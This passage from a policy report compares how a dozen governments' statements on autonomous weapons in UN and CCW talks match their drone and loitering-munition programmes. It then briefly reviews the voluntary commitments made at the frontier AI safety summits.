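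India, by contrast, is one of the world's largest arms importers, and its defence exports were worth less than $3 billion in the year to March 2025. It wants to build at home what it now buys from Israel and others, so it fears losing access to components more than losing customers.

The three also have different rivals. Iran, Israel's most powerful enemy, has not joined the CCW, so a new protocol would not bind it. Israel could reasonably expect to accept limits that Iran did not. India has two rivals in the convention, Pakistan and China. Pakistan supports negotiations and might accept the same limits as India, but China might join only a treaty that did not restrict its own weapons. India cannot ignore what China builds in order to reach a deal with Pakistan. India probably had both rivals in mind when it told the September meeting that states "inhabit different security realities".

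Türkiye has the weakest argument of this kind. Greece, the neighbour with which it has its most serious disputes, joined Brazil's August statement in favour of negotiations. Türkiye has mostly used its drones against armed groups and in other countries' wars, where its opponents had few comparable weapons. Its distrust of outside conditions comes instead from other countries' export restrictions. The government built its industry to escape them and has little reason to welcome new restrictions. The United States would not sell it armed drones, and Canada cancelled export permits for the TB2 drone's cameras in 2021 after Azerbaijan used the drones against Armenian forces. Turkish companies then replaced the foreign parts.

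### How much the three have ruled out

The answers to the four questions are much the same for all three states. Israel and Türkiye accept that humanitarian law applies and rule out nothing further. India rules out handing responsibility to machines, but no government proposes to do that. These positions don't affect any weapon the three states own or are buying, and they have made few commitments that they could break. None of the three has joined Additional Protocol I, which requires legal reviews of new weapons, and Türkiye objected to language in the draft taken from the protocol. Outsiders' information comes mainly from wreckage, sales brochures and, in Israel's case, officers who talked to journalists.

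The refusals are more informative, though not equally so. India probably meant its objection in 2023, since it accepted the embarrassment of voting in a group of five with Russia and Belarus, against most of the developing countries it often claims to speak for. Türkiye's refusal is believable because it is so specific. Israel's no votes since 2025 are harder to interpret. They fit its interests, but they also followed a change in American policy, and Israel may have cared more about siding with its main ally than about the content of a mild resolution.

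The drafting that starts in 2027 could help distinguish their motives. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the president of the Review Conference said the work should settle which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. Suppose other states offered to ban only autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would not affect the Harpy, or the Harop when it hunts radars, so Israel and India could agree without giving up any autonomous weapon they are known to own. Türkiye might have to restrict the Kargu-2, whose small warhead suits it to attacks on people. If Israel and India refused that offer, they would probably be protecting weapons they hope to have, or objecting to any binding rule at all.

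## Austria, Pakistan and Ukraine

Supporting a treaty earns a government goodwill, and most supporters own nothing that the treaty would restrict. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign briefing, counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Austria, Pakistan and Ukraine have different stakes in one. Austria leads the campaign for a treaty and has no hostile neighbour. Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban, and its main rival is much stronger. Ukraine is fighting a war in which autonomy helps its drones get past jamming, and it has said little about a treaty.

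### Austria's campaign and its army

In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW parties negotiate a binding instrument to keep weapons under meaningful human control. Austria leads the yearly resolution in the General Assembly, and in April 2024 it hosted a conference in Vienna that drew about a thousand people from more than 140 countries. Its ambassador Gregor Schusterschitz called for binding rules by 2026 at a later panel discussion, summarized in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

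Austria is not known to own or be developing a weapon that chooses its own targets on the ground. The closest it has come is probably its 2024 order for 36 Skyranger turrets, air-defence guns that find and track drones automatically while a crew decides when to fire. If the turret can also fire by itself, paragraph 25 of the UN text would probably cover it, but the limits that states have discussed would barely restrict a gun that shoots at drones over a small area. Austrian companies also make a helicopter drone, used mainly for surveillance, and the engines of the Turkish TB2 drone. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not restrict either.

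Austria can do without such weapons at little risk. It is neutral under its constitution, and nearly all its neighbours belong to NATO. It has long spent about 1 per cent of its national income on defence, though it plans to double that share by 2032. If Austria uses the larger budget to buy munitions like Germany's HX-2, its proposals could for the first time restrict its own weapons.

Austria's diplomats spend years on the campaign, and it annoys the United States. But these are low installment costs, the kind that added little credibility in Quek's experiments. A rich country can easily afford a few officials and a conference, and the campaign also brings Austria influence it would not otherwise have.

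Austria's willingness to raise the subject where it might succeed is better evidence of its sincerity. In Geneva, Austria could count on Russia to block a treaty, but no state has a veto in the General Assembly. A government that only wanted to look good would have been unwise to keep raising the subject there. Austria did keep its resolutions mild, which limited the chance that they would lead to a treaty. The campaign is good evidence that Austria wants a treaty, but little evidence of what it would give up to get one.

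Austria's parliament banned cluster munitions in 2007, before the international treaty against them existed and before Austria knew whether other states would give up theirs. By the end of 2010, the army had destroyed its stock of more than 12,000, which held about 800,000 bomblets.

Finland's experience is a reason for caution even about evidence of this kind. Finland joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 2012 and destroyed about a million of them, but after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine it decided it needed mines again, and it left the treaty in January 2026. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left at about the same time. Austria has no border with Russia and has never faced such a choice.

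### A way around the veto

Supporters of a treaty can also show how much they want one by using Article 8 of the CCW. As Stop Killer Robots explains, it lets any party propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the UN secretary-general must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. By September 2026, 70 parties had said they were ready to negotiate.

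Panama suggested exploring this route at that month's preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria said at the same meeting that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing. Yet its own treaty proposal went to the Review Conference, where one objection was enough to defeat it.

Austria had practical reasons not to use Article 8. Under the article, states must adopt a new protocol the same way they adopted the convention in 1980, by consensus, so Russia could attend the conference and try to block the result. The United States and China might also stay away, leaving a treaty among countries that mostly don't build the weapons. But a written proposal would force the 70 parties to decide whether they want negotiations even when the largest military powers object. A government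 that signs a joint statement only because it expects a veto would probably find a reason to wait.

### Pakistan and its stronger neighbour

Pakistan called for a ban on autonomous weapons at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013. By then, American drones had been attacking targets in its border regions for nine years. Those drones had human pilots, but the experience helps explain why Pakistani diplomats took an early interest in autonomous weapons. The Washington Post reported later that year that Pakistani officials had privately approved some of the strikes their government condemned, which is a reason to read the diplomats' public statements carefully.

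Pakistan has stayed involved since. Its ambassador presided over the 2016 conference that created the group of experts, and in 2023 it submitted its own proposal for a legal instrument. In September 2025 it joined Brazil's statement that the rolling text, though a work in progress, was a "sufficient basis" for fulfilling the group's mandate. When delegations objected in March 2026 that "human control" was not a term of existing law, Pakistan answered that the test should be whether the safeguards can meet the challenges of this century, Varella reports. It also helped raise the concern that the exclusion for a "specific group of targets" was a loophole. Pakistan would have had little reason to ask for a broader treaty if it only wanted credit for supporting a weak one.

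Most of the weapons Pakistan is known to have would fall outside such a treaty. It first used its own armed drone, the Burraq, in combat in 2015, and has since acquired larger Chinese and Turkish models. Human operators pilot these drones and choose their targets. During the fighting of May 2025, India said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones against 36 places in one night, possibly to test Indian air defences. India also displayed wreckage it identified as the YIHA-III, a one-way attack drone developed with Turkish help. This type of drone can simply fly to coordinates its crew enters before launch. The Pakistani air force opened a centre for AI in 2020, but there is no public evidence that Pakistan has fielded a munition that chooses its own targets.

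Pakistan could be seeking limits mainly to restrain India. The Stockholm institute SIPRI estimates that India spent about $86 billion on its armed forces in 2024 and Pakistan about $10 billion. A treaty that restricted weapons like the Harpy and the Harop would take more away from India, and Pakistan would avoid an arms race it can't afford.

Pakistan's conduct in other talks supports this reading. Since 2009 it has used the consensus rule of another UN forum, the Conference on Disarmament, to block negotiations on a treaty to end production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. It argues that the treaty would lock in India's larger stocks. Pakistan has also refused to join the ban on anti-personnel mines because it considers the mines necessary for defending its long border with India. It tends to support arms control when India would lose more from it and to resist it otherwise.

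Fear of India is probably not Pakistan's only motive for supporting a treaty, since the drones over Pakistan in 2013 were American. Pakistan's support can be sincere even if it is self-interested, and self-interest makes it believable, as it does India's resistance. If Pakistan fears Indian autonomous weapons, it has good reason to want a treaty and to comply with it for as long as India does.

Pakistan also risks little by supporting a new protocol. Under Article 7 of the CCW, a protocol binds a party only in its relations with others that have accepted the same protocol or declare that they will apply it. Unless the new protocol said otherwise, Pakistan would have no duty to follow it in a war with India, the conflict it worries about most, if India stayed out of the protocol. If India joined, the limits would hurt India more than Pakistan.

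This calculation could change, because cheap autonomy may eventually help the weaker side. A country with fewer aircraft and trained pilots could use software to send a swarm of many munitions at once. Pakistan buys about four fifths of its imported arms from China, which is developing such swarms. If China offered to sell Pakistan a swarm and Pakistan kept asking for strict rules, its position would be much more informative than it is now.

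### Ukraine's guidance software

A drone flown by radio is most likely to lose its signal just before impact. As it descends, hills and buildings block the link, and the jammers are usually near the target. With terminal guidance software, the pilot needs the link only until the target is marked.

Kateryna Bondar reported in a March 2025 study for CSIS that such software could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Ukraine needs five to ten drones for each hit at the lower rates, while four drones would produce about three hits at the higher ones. The estimate probably describes favourable conditions, but even half that improvement would matter to an army that is short of pilots as well as drones.

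Bondar found that only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, or 0.5 per cent, had AI guidance. The number then grew quickly. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. Its kit lets a drone follow a moving target that the operator has selected. Ukraine has not published a reliable total for 2026, and many of its drones still depend on a pilot until impact. Some of these avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable instead of using terminal guidance.

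Other Ukrainian systems leave more to software:

- In the June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, 117 drones took off from trucks hidden deep inside Russia. Ukraine's security service said that pilots flew them, but that some drones lost their signal and continued with AI along a planned route to a designated target.
- Software from the company Swarmer lets a few drones divide up an attack and decide when each will strike. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used it more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Soldiers chose the target area, and a person still authorized the attack.
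- The Sky Sentinel, a gun turret for shooting down Russian attack drones, reportedly needs almost no human involvement once its crew has set it up.
- The maker of the Saker Scout told New Scientist in October 2023 that its drone could recognize 64 types of military object, and that Ukraine had used it on a small scale to attack without human oversight.

The Saker claim is the only one of these that describes a drone choosing its own targets on the ground, and it came from a company with a commercial interest. Evidence of an autonomous attack is therefore weaker for Ukraine than for Russia, whose later V2U drones carried no radio. Stop Killer Robots, citing a New York Times Magazine article, says that autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield in Ukraine, and Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) calls them a "battlefield reality" there.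 Neither statement distinguishes drones that follow a marked target from drones that look for one.

Ukrainian officials and manufacturers generally say that a person approves each strike. With terminal guidance that is usually true, but the person approves the strike before the link fails, and nobody can withdraw the approval afterwards. Ukraine doesn't appear to have published a rule requiring approval, or a review process like the Pentagon's.

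### A position mostly at second hand

Ukraine's clearest statement on autonomous weapons came from Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation. In January 2023 he told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step" and that Ukraine was doing a lot of research on them. He became defence minister three years later. Ukraine depends on governments that say humans must stay in control, so the admission was mildly against its interest. Fedorov may also have meant to worry Russia.

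Ukraine did not join the 2025 call for negotiations. It was also not among the 26 parties that spoke in the September 2026 debate on a new mandate, according to the United Nations transcript. Pakistan did not speak either, but its views were already on record.

Bot Mutiny reports that in November the Guardian listed Ukraine among the European and NATO states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. The same summary names Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted a new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. A state could apparently belong to both groups, so the Guardian's list doesn't show that Ukraine wants binding limits. Ukraine also had a reason to side with its European supporters against Russia, whatever it thought of the rules.

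### What a state at war can promise

Ukraine has already had to reconsider its peacetime promise not to use anti-personnel mines. It joined the treaty banning them in 2006 and destroyed millions of Soviet-era mines, but in June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky decided to withdraw. Under the treaty, a country at war can't leave until the fighting ends, so Ukraine told the UN the next month that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. Several treaty members objected that suspension isn't allowed either. Russia, which never joined, had been using such mines throughout the invasion.

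A promise to give up autonomous weapons after the war would face similar pressure. Ukraine would have factories, trained crews and export customers, and would still need to prepare for another Russian attack. It also has reason to distrust unenforced assurances. In 1994 it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders, a promise Russia has since broken.

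The CCW's rules would make it easier for Ukraine to join a protocol, because Article 7 would leave it free to use the forbidden weapons against Russia if Russia stayed out. Its membership would therefore not be much evidence of restraint in the war that matters most to it. A separate treaty like the mine ban, which applies whatever an enemy does, would demand more, and Ukraine's experience with mines suggests that its commitment might not last.

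Ukraine's partners could make a later promise more credible. The Pentagon paid for the Auterion kits and Germany has financed other drones, so both could attach conditions to future deliveries. Ukraine also wants to join the European Union, whose members could raise the subject during accession talks. But these governments are unlikely to punish Ukraine for using a weapon that Russia also uses, and several want to buy what Ukraine has learned to build.

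A narrow promise that took effect immediately would be easier to believe than a broad one that took effect later. Ukraine could promise, for example, that its software will never select a person as a target. Pilots could still attack soldiers, and drones could still follow a marked tank through jamming. Russia examines captured Ukrainian drones and would want to publicize any violation it found, though it might also invent one.

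### Which weapons the rules would catch

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to go further than the UN group's text (ICRC 2026). It proposes to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and to allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as a tank but not a civilian van that soldiers have borrowed. The table compares the group's 2025 draft and these stricter proposals with the weapons that each state is known or reported to have.

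| State | Most relevant weapons | 2025 draft | Red Cross proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Air-defence guns | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |
| Pakistan | Piloted drones and one-way drones sent to fixed coordinates | No known effect | No known effect |
| Ukraine | Drones that follow a marked target | Mostly outside its scope | Mostly outside their scope |
| Ukraine | Drones that may find their own targets | Limits on targets, area and duration | A ban on attacking people or borrowed civilian vehicles |

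Strict rules would therefore require Austria and Pakistan to give up almost nothing today. Austria's support still suggests that its government will do the work of negotiating, and Pakistan's shows which weapons it fears. But neither country's support is good evidence of how it would behave if it came to depend on such weapons. India's and Türkiye's objections are a better guide to their future conduct, because both countries have weapons that the rules might restrict.

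Of the three, only Ukraine is a case where the answer depends on details. Most of its guided drones could comply with either set of rules because a pilot marks the target. The software that Fedorov called inevitable might not comply, especially if it looked for infantry, who are among the main targets of small drones. If Ukraine endorsed a ban on autonomous attacks against people while the war continued, it would give up an option that its defence minister has said he expects to need. No supporter of a treaty has yet offered to give up as much, and nothing in the reports from Geneva suggests that Ukraine has either.

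## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Adding Austria, Pakistan and Ukraine makes twelve governments to compare. The table shows votes on Austria's resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee in October 2026, unless an entry gives another year. "Not against" again means a yes vote, an abstention or an absence.

| State | Position in 2026 | Latest known vote | What its definition or preferred wording leaves out | Strongest program evidence | Best-supported reading |
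|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding guidelines only | No | Drones that could attack alone but are not meant to | Request for about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Sincere refusal; vague assurances about human judgment |
| Russia | No negotiations, no list of prohibitions | No | "Ordnance", arguably including drones that crash into targets | Wreckage of V2U drones without a radio | Sincere refusal; a weapon that seems to contradict one assurance |
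| China | A treaty when conditions are "mature" | Abstained in 2025, not against in 2026 | Any weapon that people can stop, that discriminates or that doesn't evolve | Purchase of the Harpy; requests for AI that identifies and strikes targets | Weak hedge |
| United Kingdom | Negotiations, legal status open | Not against | No official definition | More than £1 billion for digital capabilities, chiefly a targeting web | Cheap pledges, then low-risk support |
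| France | Negotiations on the UN draft | Not against | Weapons that cannot rewrite their own orders | Reported order for about 460 small loitering munitions | Weak hedge |
| Germany | Negotiations on the UN draft | Not against | Weapons under some human control | About €540 million in loitering munition contracts | Weak hedge |
| Israel | No binding rules | No | Weapons not designed to attack alone | Harpy and Harop | Refusal that fits its weapons and its main ally's vote |
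| India | More discussion first | Abstained in 2025, not against in 2026 | Weapons not designed to attack alone | Harpy and Harop purchases | Sincere reluctance |
| Türkiye | Non-binding text only | Abstained in 2025, not against in 2026 | No narrow definition known | Kargu-2 | Sincere refusal of binding rules |
| Austria | A binding treaty | Yes | No narrow definition known | 36 air-defence turrets | Sincere, with little to give up |
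| Pakistan | Negotiations on a treaty | Not against | No narrow definition known | Piloted drones and one-way drones | Sincere and self-interested, with little to give up |
| Ukraine | Reportedly willing to accept a new protocol | Not against | No public definition known | Guidance kits that follow a marked target | Too little said to classify |

### Weapons and positions

The United States, Russia, Israel, India and Türkiye resisted binding rules most clearly in 2026, and all five have weapons or programs that such rules might restrict. But France and Germany called for negotiations even though they are buying loitering munitions. Britain, China and Ukraine want more autonomy in their weapons but have not openly rejected a treaty. A weapons program therefore helps identify governments that might refuse binding rules, but it does not reliably predict whether a particular one will.

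South Korea has also bought the Harpy, and neither Israel nor any of the weapon's four known customers discussed here has campaigned for a treaty that would restrict it. Armenia, which Azerbaijan attacked with Harops, co-sponsored Austria's 2025 resolution. Austria is the only state in the table of twelve that appears on the list of sponsors that Stop Killer Robots published.

Alliances also affect how states vote. Belarus and North Korea vote with Russia although neither has a prominent autonomous weapons program, and Israel's no votes may be partly due to Washington's.

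Fewer states support a proposal when it requires more of them. The October resolution received 163 votes in favor, but only 76 states were ready to negotiate on the actual draft. At the Review Conference, according to Løvold, a clear majority first backed a binding protocol by 2028, but only about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Many of the governments that voted yes in New York probably wanted a treaty only mildly or did not expect one soon.

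A parliament can make such a position firmer, though sometimes only slightly. On 30 November the foreign affairs committee of Austria's parliament voted unanimously for a ban on autonomous weapons, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026). The resolution supports the foreign ministry's position but, unlike Austria's 2007 ban on cluster munitions, is not a law. A unanimous vote was also easier because no party had to vote against a weapon the army owns.

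### Where the definitions stop

Britain, Germany, France, China and Russia have all at some point defined autonomous weapons in ways that exclude, or arguably exclude, a munition that hunts tanks within limits set by its crew. Russia's exclusion of "ordnance" fits the V2U closely, and the changes Israel wanted in paragraph 25 would have helped the Harop. These two examples are consistent with governments choosing definitions that exclude the weapons they buy, but they don't show that every government did so.

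The British, German and Chinese definitions are much narrower, covering only weapons that no army was about to buy. A government that only wanted to exempt a particular drone could have chosen a far less extreme definition. These definitions had the broader effect of making the whole subject a matter for the future.

Governments seem to define autonomous weapons more narrowly when the definition determines which weapons are ruled out. Britain attached its 2017 definition to a pledge not to develop such weapons, China attached its five criteria to a ban, and France used its narrow category for weapons it renounces. The Pentagon's definition is much broader, but a weapon that meets it only needs a review. Paragraph 25 is broad too, and France and China accepted it once it was clear that it prohibited nothing. Russia fits this pattern less well because it has kept a narrow definition while opposing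 any ban, perhaps because a narrow definition also leaves less to discuss.

If this pattern holds, agreement on paragraph 25 is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because the dispute over scope could return as soon as negotiators attach a prohibition to the paragraph.

### Whether words changed a weapon

There appears to be no public case of a government cancelling, delaying or redesigning an autonomous weapon because of something it said in Geneva. Several episodes come close, but each has another explanation.

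The South Korean company DoDAAM originally built its Super aEgis II gun turret to fire by itself. One of its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the company changed the product because all its customers had asked for safeguards, fearing the gun would make a mistake. In 2019 the US Army published a notice asking industry for technology to help combat vehicles find and engage targets faster, in a project called ATLAS. After alarmed press coverage, the Army added a reminder that the work remained subject to Directive 3000.09, but it did not change the planned system.

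The evidence linking diplomacy to weapons programs is stronger for blinding lasers. In September 1995 the Pentagon adopted a policy against lasers designed to blind people permanently. In October the CCW parties agreed on a protocol banning their use, and the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that the Army had been close to fielding. The timing doesn't prove that diplomacy caused the cancellation, but a public position and the cancellation of a named program came within about two months of each other. Nobody has documented a similar sequence for autonomous weapons.

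Governments' silence is some evidence that they have made few such changes, because a government that had given up a weapon on principle would have good reason to say so. Supporters of a treaty could use the example to press others, and the United States could use it to show that its directive works without a treaty. Governments might still have made such changes in secret, since they rarely publish legal reviews.

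Russia provides the clearest case of a weapon's design changing after a state's statement, and the change went against what Russia had said. Russia told the UN that such weapons should allow intervention, and the V2U later lost its modem.

### What disappeared from the September report

The UN group's report of September 2026 was not binding, as the chair had said repeatedly. But American and Russian diplomats spent roughly 15 hours cutting it on the last day, according to the Washington Post investigation that NV summarizes. Each country brought a team of about ten lawyers, nearly twice the size of other delegations, and the changes came so fast that smaller delegations struggled to follow. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions, so any innocent explanation for the cuts has to come from the law and the technology.

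Human Rights Watch lists references to design and development among the deletions. Without them, the text offers less basis for criticizing a laboratory or a prototype. That suits any country that wants to experiment first and decide on limits later. But humanitarian law mostly governs conduct in war, and the protocol on blinding lasers does not forbid developing them either. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told the preparatory meeting that the report keeps measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, so some expectations about the period before use seem to have survived.

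Much of the case against letting machines target people is ethical, so a government that wants to keep that option has a reason to delete the reference to ethical considerations, even though the reference would not have given commanders practical guidance. A lawyer could reply that states disagree about ethics and that a legal text should stick to duties everyone recognizes. The CCW's preamble already includes "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", which weakens that reply but also means that deleting the reference changed less than it might seem.

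Predictability and reliability matter most for weapons that recognize targets with machine learning, since these can fail in conditions their developers never tested. A government that wants to field cheap drones quickly would find both standards inconvenient. "Predictable" is also ambiguous. A crew can know that its munition will attack only armoured vehicles without knowing which one it will hit, so a strict reading would rule out every weapon that searches for a target. According to the chair, the report still requires that people be able to understand a system's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This covers part of what predictability meant, but it does not obviously limit how often the weapon may fail.

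Deleting the explainability requirement is the easiest to explain innocently. There is generally no way to get a reason from an image-recognition network for classifying an object as a tank, and a strict requirement might have applied even to software that follows a target a pilot has marked. Traceability is different because it mostly means keeping records of data, tests, settings and orders. The munition's own log may be destroyed with it, but the log at the ground station can survive. Armies have some reason to fear that detailed records would help an enemy if they leaked. But an investigator would need those records after a strike on a hospital, and deleting this requirement mainly protects the people who would be questioned.

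The Post also reported that the two delegations removed a provision for humans to verify military targets identified by AI before a strike. If it applied to every target, that provision would have amounted to a ban on autonomous weapons, since a weapon that waits for verification no longer selects and attacks on its own. Governments that had agreed only to discuss limits could fairly object to that. The provision would also have slowed attacks. The newspaper reported that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. That system probably was not a weapon under paragraph 25, but a norm of careful verification would be awkward for any army working at that pace.

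Human Rights Watch adds that the text's scope narrowed from international law as a whole to humanitarian law. The chair described the standard for human control as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could be somewhat wider than humanitarian law. Both versions fit a convention about war and largely exclude police and border forces.

The American cuts are harder to explain as objections to the substance, because the Pentagon already accepts much of it. Its ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for systems to be "traceable" and "reliable", and Directive 3000.09 applies those principles to autonomous weapons. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, also relays the Post's observation that several deleted provisions resemble the directive. The United States may not have wanted a text that other countries could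 hold it to, or it may have wanted room to loosen the directive, which the president had just ordered the Pentagon to revise. The revised directive would help decide between these explanations once it is public.

Russia has no comparable public rules, so its cuts are consistent with its general opposition. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including" the United States and Russia, so other states may also have welcomed the deletions and let those two take the criticism.

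Delegates argued over the elements through the night, evidently because they expected the text to shape later negotiations, or at least later criticism.

### The REAIM summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began outside the UN, and the documents signed there are not binding. In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts had not invited Russia. In Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 governments endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed "Pathways to Action". Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed. Hiebert names China, Israel, Russia and the United States among those that did not.

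The documents became more specific, and the last was meant to put the ideas of the first two into practice, so the falling numbers don't necessarily mean that governments cared less about responsible use. The last document drew on an expert report that recommended human responsibility throughout a system's life and a ban on AI ever authorizing a nuclear strike. Nuclear powers may have disliked the proposed ban, although Britain and France signed the document.

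The new administration's attitude is a better explanation for the change in the American position than the wording of the texts, because the United States supported one UN resolution on military AI and then opposed a similar one. It voted for the first in the General Assembly in 2024. In 2025 it voted against the second, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The 2025 resolution arranged three days of discussion among member states, which the United States called a possible step on an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. China's position is harder to interpret, because it signed the vaguest document and declined the two that asked for more.

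A government that refuses to sign a non-binding declaration shows that it sees some disadvantage in signing, since otherwise it would normally sign for the goodwill. It may object because voluntary standards can become expectations, or because it dislikes the forum. Its refusal does not show that it plans to do what the declaration discourages. Russia has been unusually frank about its position. One of its diplomats told a UN debate in May 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control, and that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

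By 2026 China and the United States had both declined a soft-law text at the summits, and Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, describes Russia as opposed to any regulation, soft or hard. This weakens the common advice, which Creutz also gives, that states seeking strict rules would make more progress with the great powers through soft law than through hard regulation. The advice was reasonable in 2023.

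### The case that the talk mattered

The best evidence that the talks have had an effect is the spread of a shared vocabulary. In 2013 most governments had no public position on how much a human must do before a machine attacks. By 2026 all the parties to the CCW, including Russia, had accepted a text that requires control and human judgment. Britain had dropped its 2017 definition, France had accepted that its own munitions belong in the talks, and China had made human control a condition for acceptable weapons. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also mentions human control.

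Such language can have an effect slowly. An officer who learns during training that human judgment is required may design procedures around it, and a parliamentary committee can ask whether a new drone complies. To criticize Britain's 2017 definition, the Lords committee needed an international discussion to compare the definition with, and Russia's 2024 submission gave outsiders a standard for judging the V2U. If officials never proposed a weapon because they expected trouble, that decision would leave no public trace.

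The counterargument is that the language mostly followed existing policy. The Pentagon adopted its standard of human judgment about 18 months before the first expert meeting in Geneva, and the American declaration of 2023 largely restated American practice. Armies also want control for their own reasons, since a weapon that attacks the wrong vehicle wastes a munition and may kill their own soldiers. Governments adopted wording loose enough to fit what they were already buying. After the September report, Russia told the preparatory meeting that its position on regulation was unchanged and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

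The reply works well for the United States and Russia. It works less well for Britain and France, whose public positions changed, plausibly because of the international debate. But neither country's new position visibly ruled out a weapon. There is evidence that the debate affects what governments feel obliged to say and what critics can ask them, but not yet that it affects what they build.

### Gaps in the evidence

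Secrecy distorts the comparison, since a country that had a drone as advanced as the V2U but was not at war would look restrained. China is the most likely example, and Israel, with its unannounced systems, may be another. Software updates could also add target selection to thousands of munitions already listed in the table without a new order.

Many of the facts about the talks come from organizations that want a treaty. They attended the talks when most reporters did not, but they are more likely to notice a deleted safeguard than a reasonable objection to it. Early accounts of the deletions also relied on participants, because the agreed text was not yet public when AFP published *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

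News reports differ on who blocked a treaty in November. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel, Russia and the United States, while Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026) adds India. Official records can also be unreliable. The catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the plenary vote on that year's resolution as 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, and lists China and Russia as sponsors. The sponsor listing is almost certainly a clerical error, because Russia had voted against the text in committee.

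States' public positions may also be simpler than their real ones. Blanchard and Goussac interviewed officials from every UN regional group in confidence and found that governments weigh many considerations they rarely mention in the debate. Some seemingly firm opponents may be willing to bargain, and some supporters may have doubts.

This report covers these twelve states because they are powerful, vocal or at war, not because they represent the CCW's 128 parties. South Korea, which Creutz lists with Israel as a heavy investor, would have been a useful addition, since it hosted a REAIM summit while reportedly resisting binding rules. Adding the many supporters of binding rules that own no autonomous weapons would make the link between owning the weapons and opposing the rules look stronger, but it would not show much about how those supporters would behave if they began to buy them. Several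 of the twelve also vote with their allies, so they amount to fewer than twelve independent cases.

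## What governments have promised on frontier AI safety

Nine of these twelve governments have also promised to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They did so in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), which 28 countries and the European Union joined. Russia and Pakistan did not take part, and Austria took part only as a member of the EU. Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Everything they endorsed at these summits is voluntary, and they appointed nobody to check compliance.

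| Text | What governments undertook | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Cooperate on frontier risks, develop national policies, support shared research | No date, except to meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 2024 | Cooperate on safety science, partly through public institutes | No date |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Develop proposals for severe-risk thresholds | The Paris summit |
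| Paris statement, 2025 | Pursue shared priorities such as wider access, trust and sustainability | No date |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Share tools and good practice | No date |

### The summit texts

The Bletchley signatories, including the United States and China, accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. But they resolved only to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", so a government that tested no models and passed no laws could say that it had not yet judged any action appropriate. They also agreed that their policies could differ with "national circumstances". China uses almost the same phrase when it asks to choose its own controls on autonomous weapons.

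Governments kept the promises in the declaration that outsiders can check. They met in Seoul six months later, and they backed the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK Government, 2024), ten countries and the EU affirmed the value of working together, and most of them formed a network of safety institutes that November. The network still exists, but its members removed "safety" from its name in December 2025.

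The most specific promise came from the ministers of 27 countries and the EU in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). They promised to work out when a model's risks become severe, for example because it could help someone build a biological weapon or could evade human oversight. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Declaration on Commitments to Address Severe AI Risks* records that proposals were due for discussion at the summit in France. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreements, according to MLex (2024).

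The Paris statement contained no such thresholds. Its signatories praised the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and turned to other subjects, such as jobs and energy use. Ministers may have exchanged proposals in private, but in public the only government promise with a specific output and a deadline lapsed, apparently without consequences.

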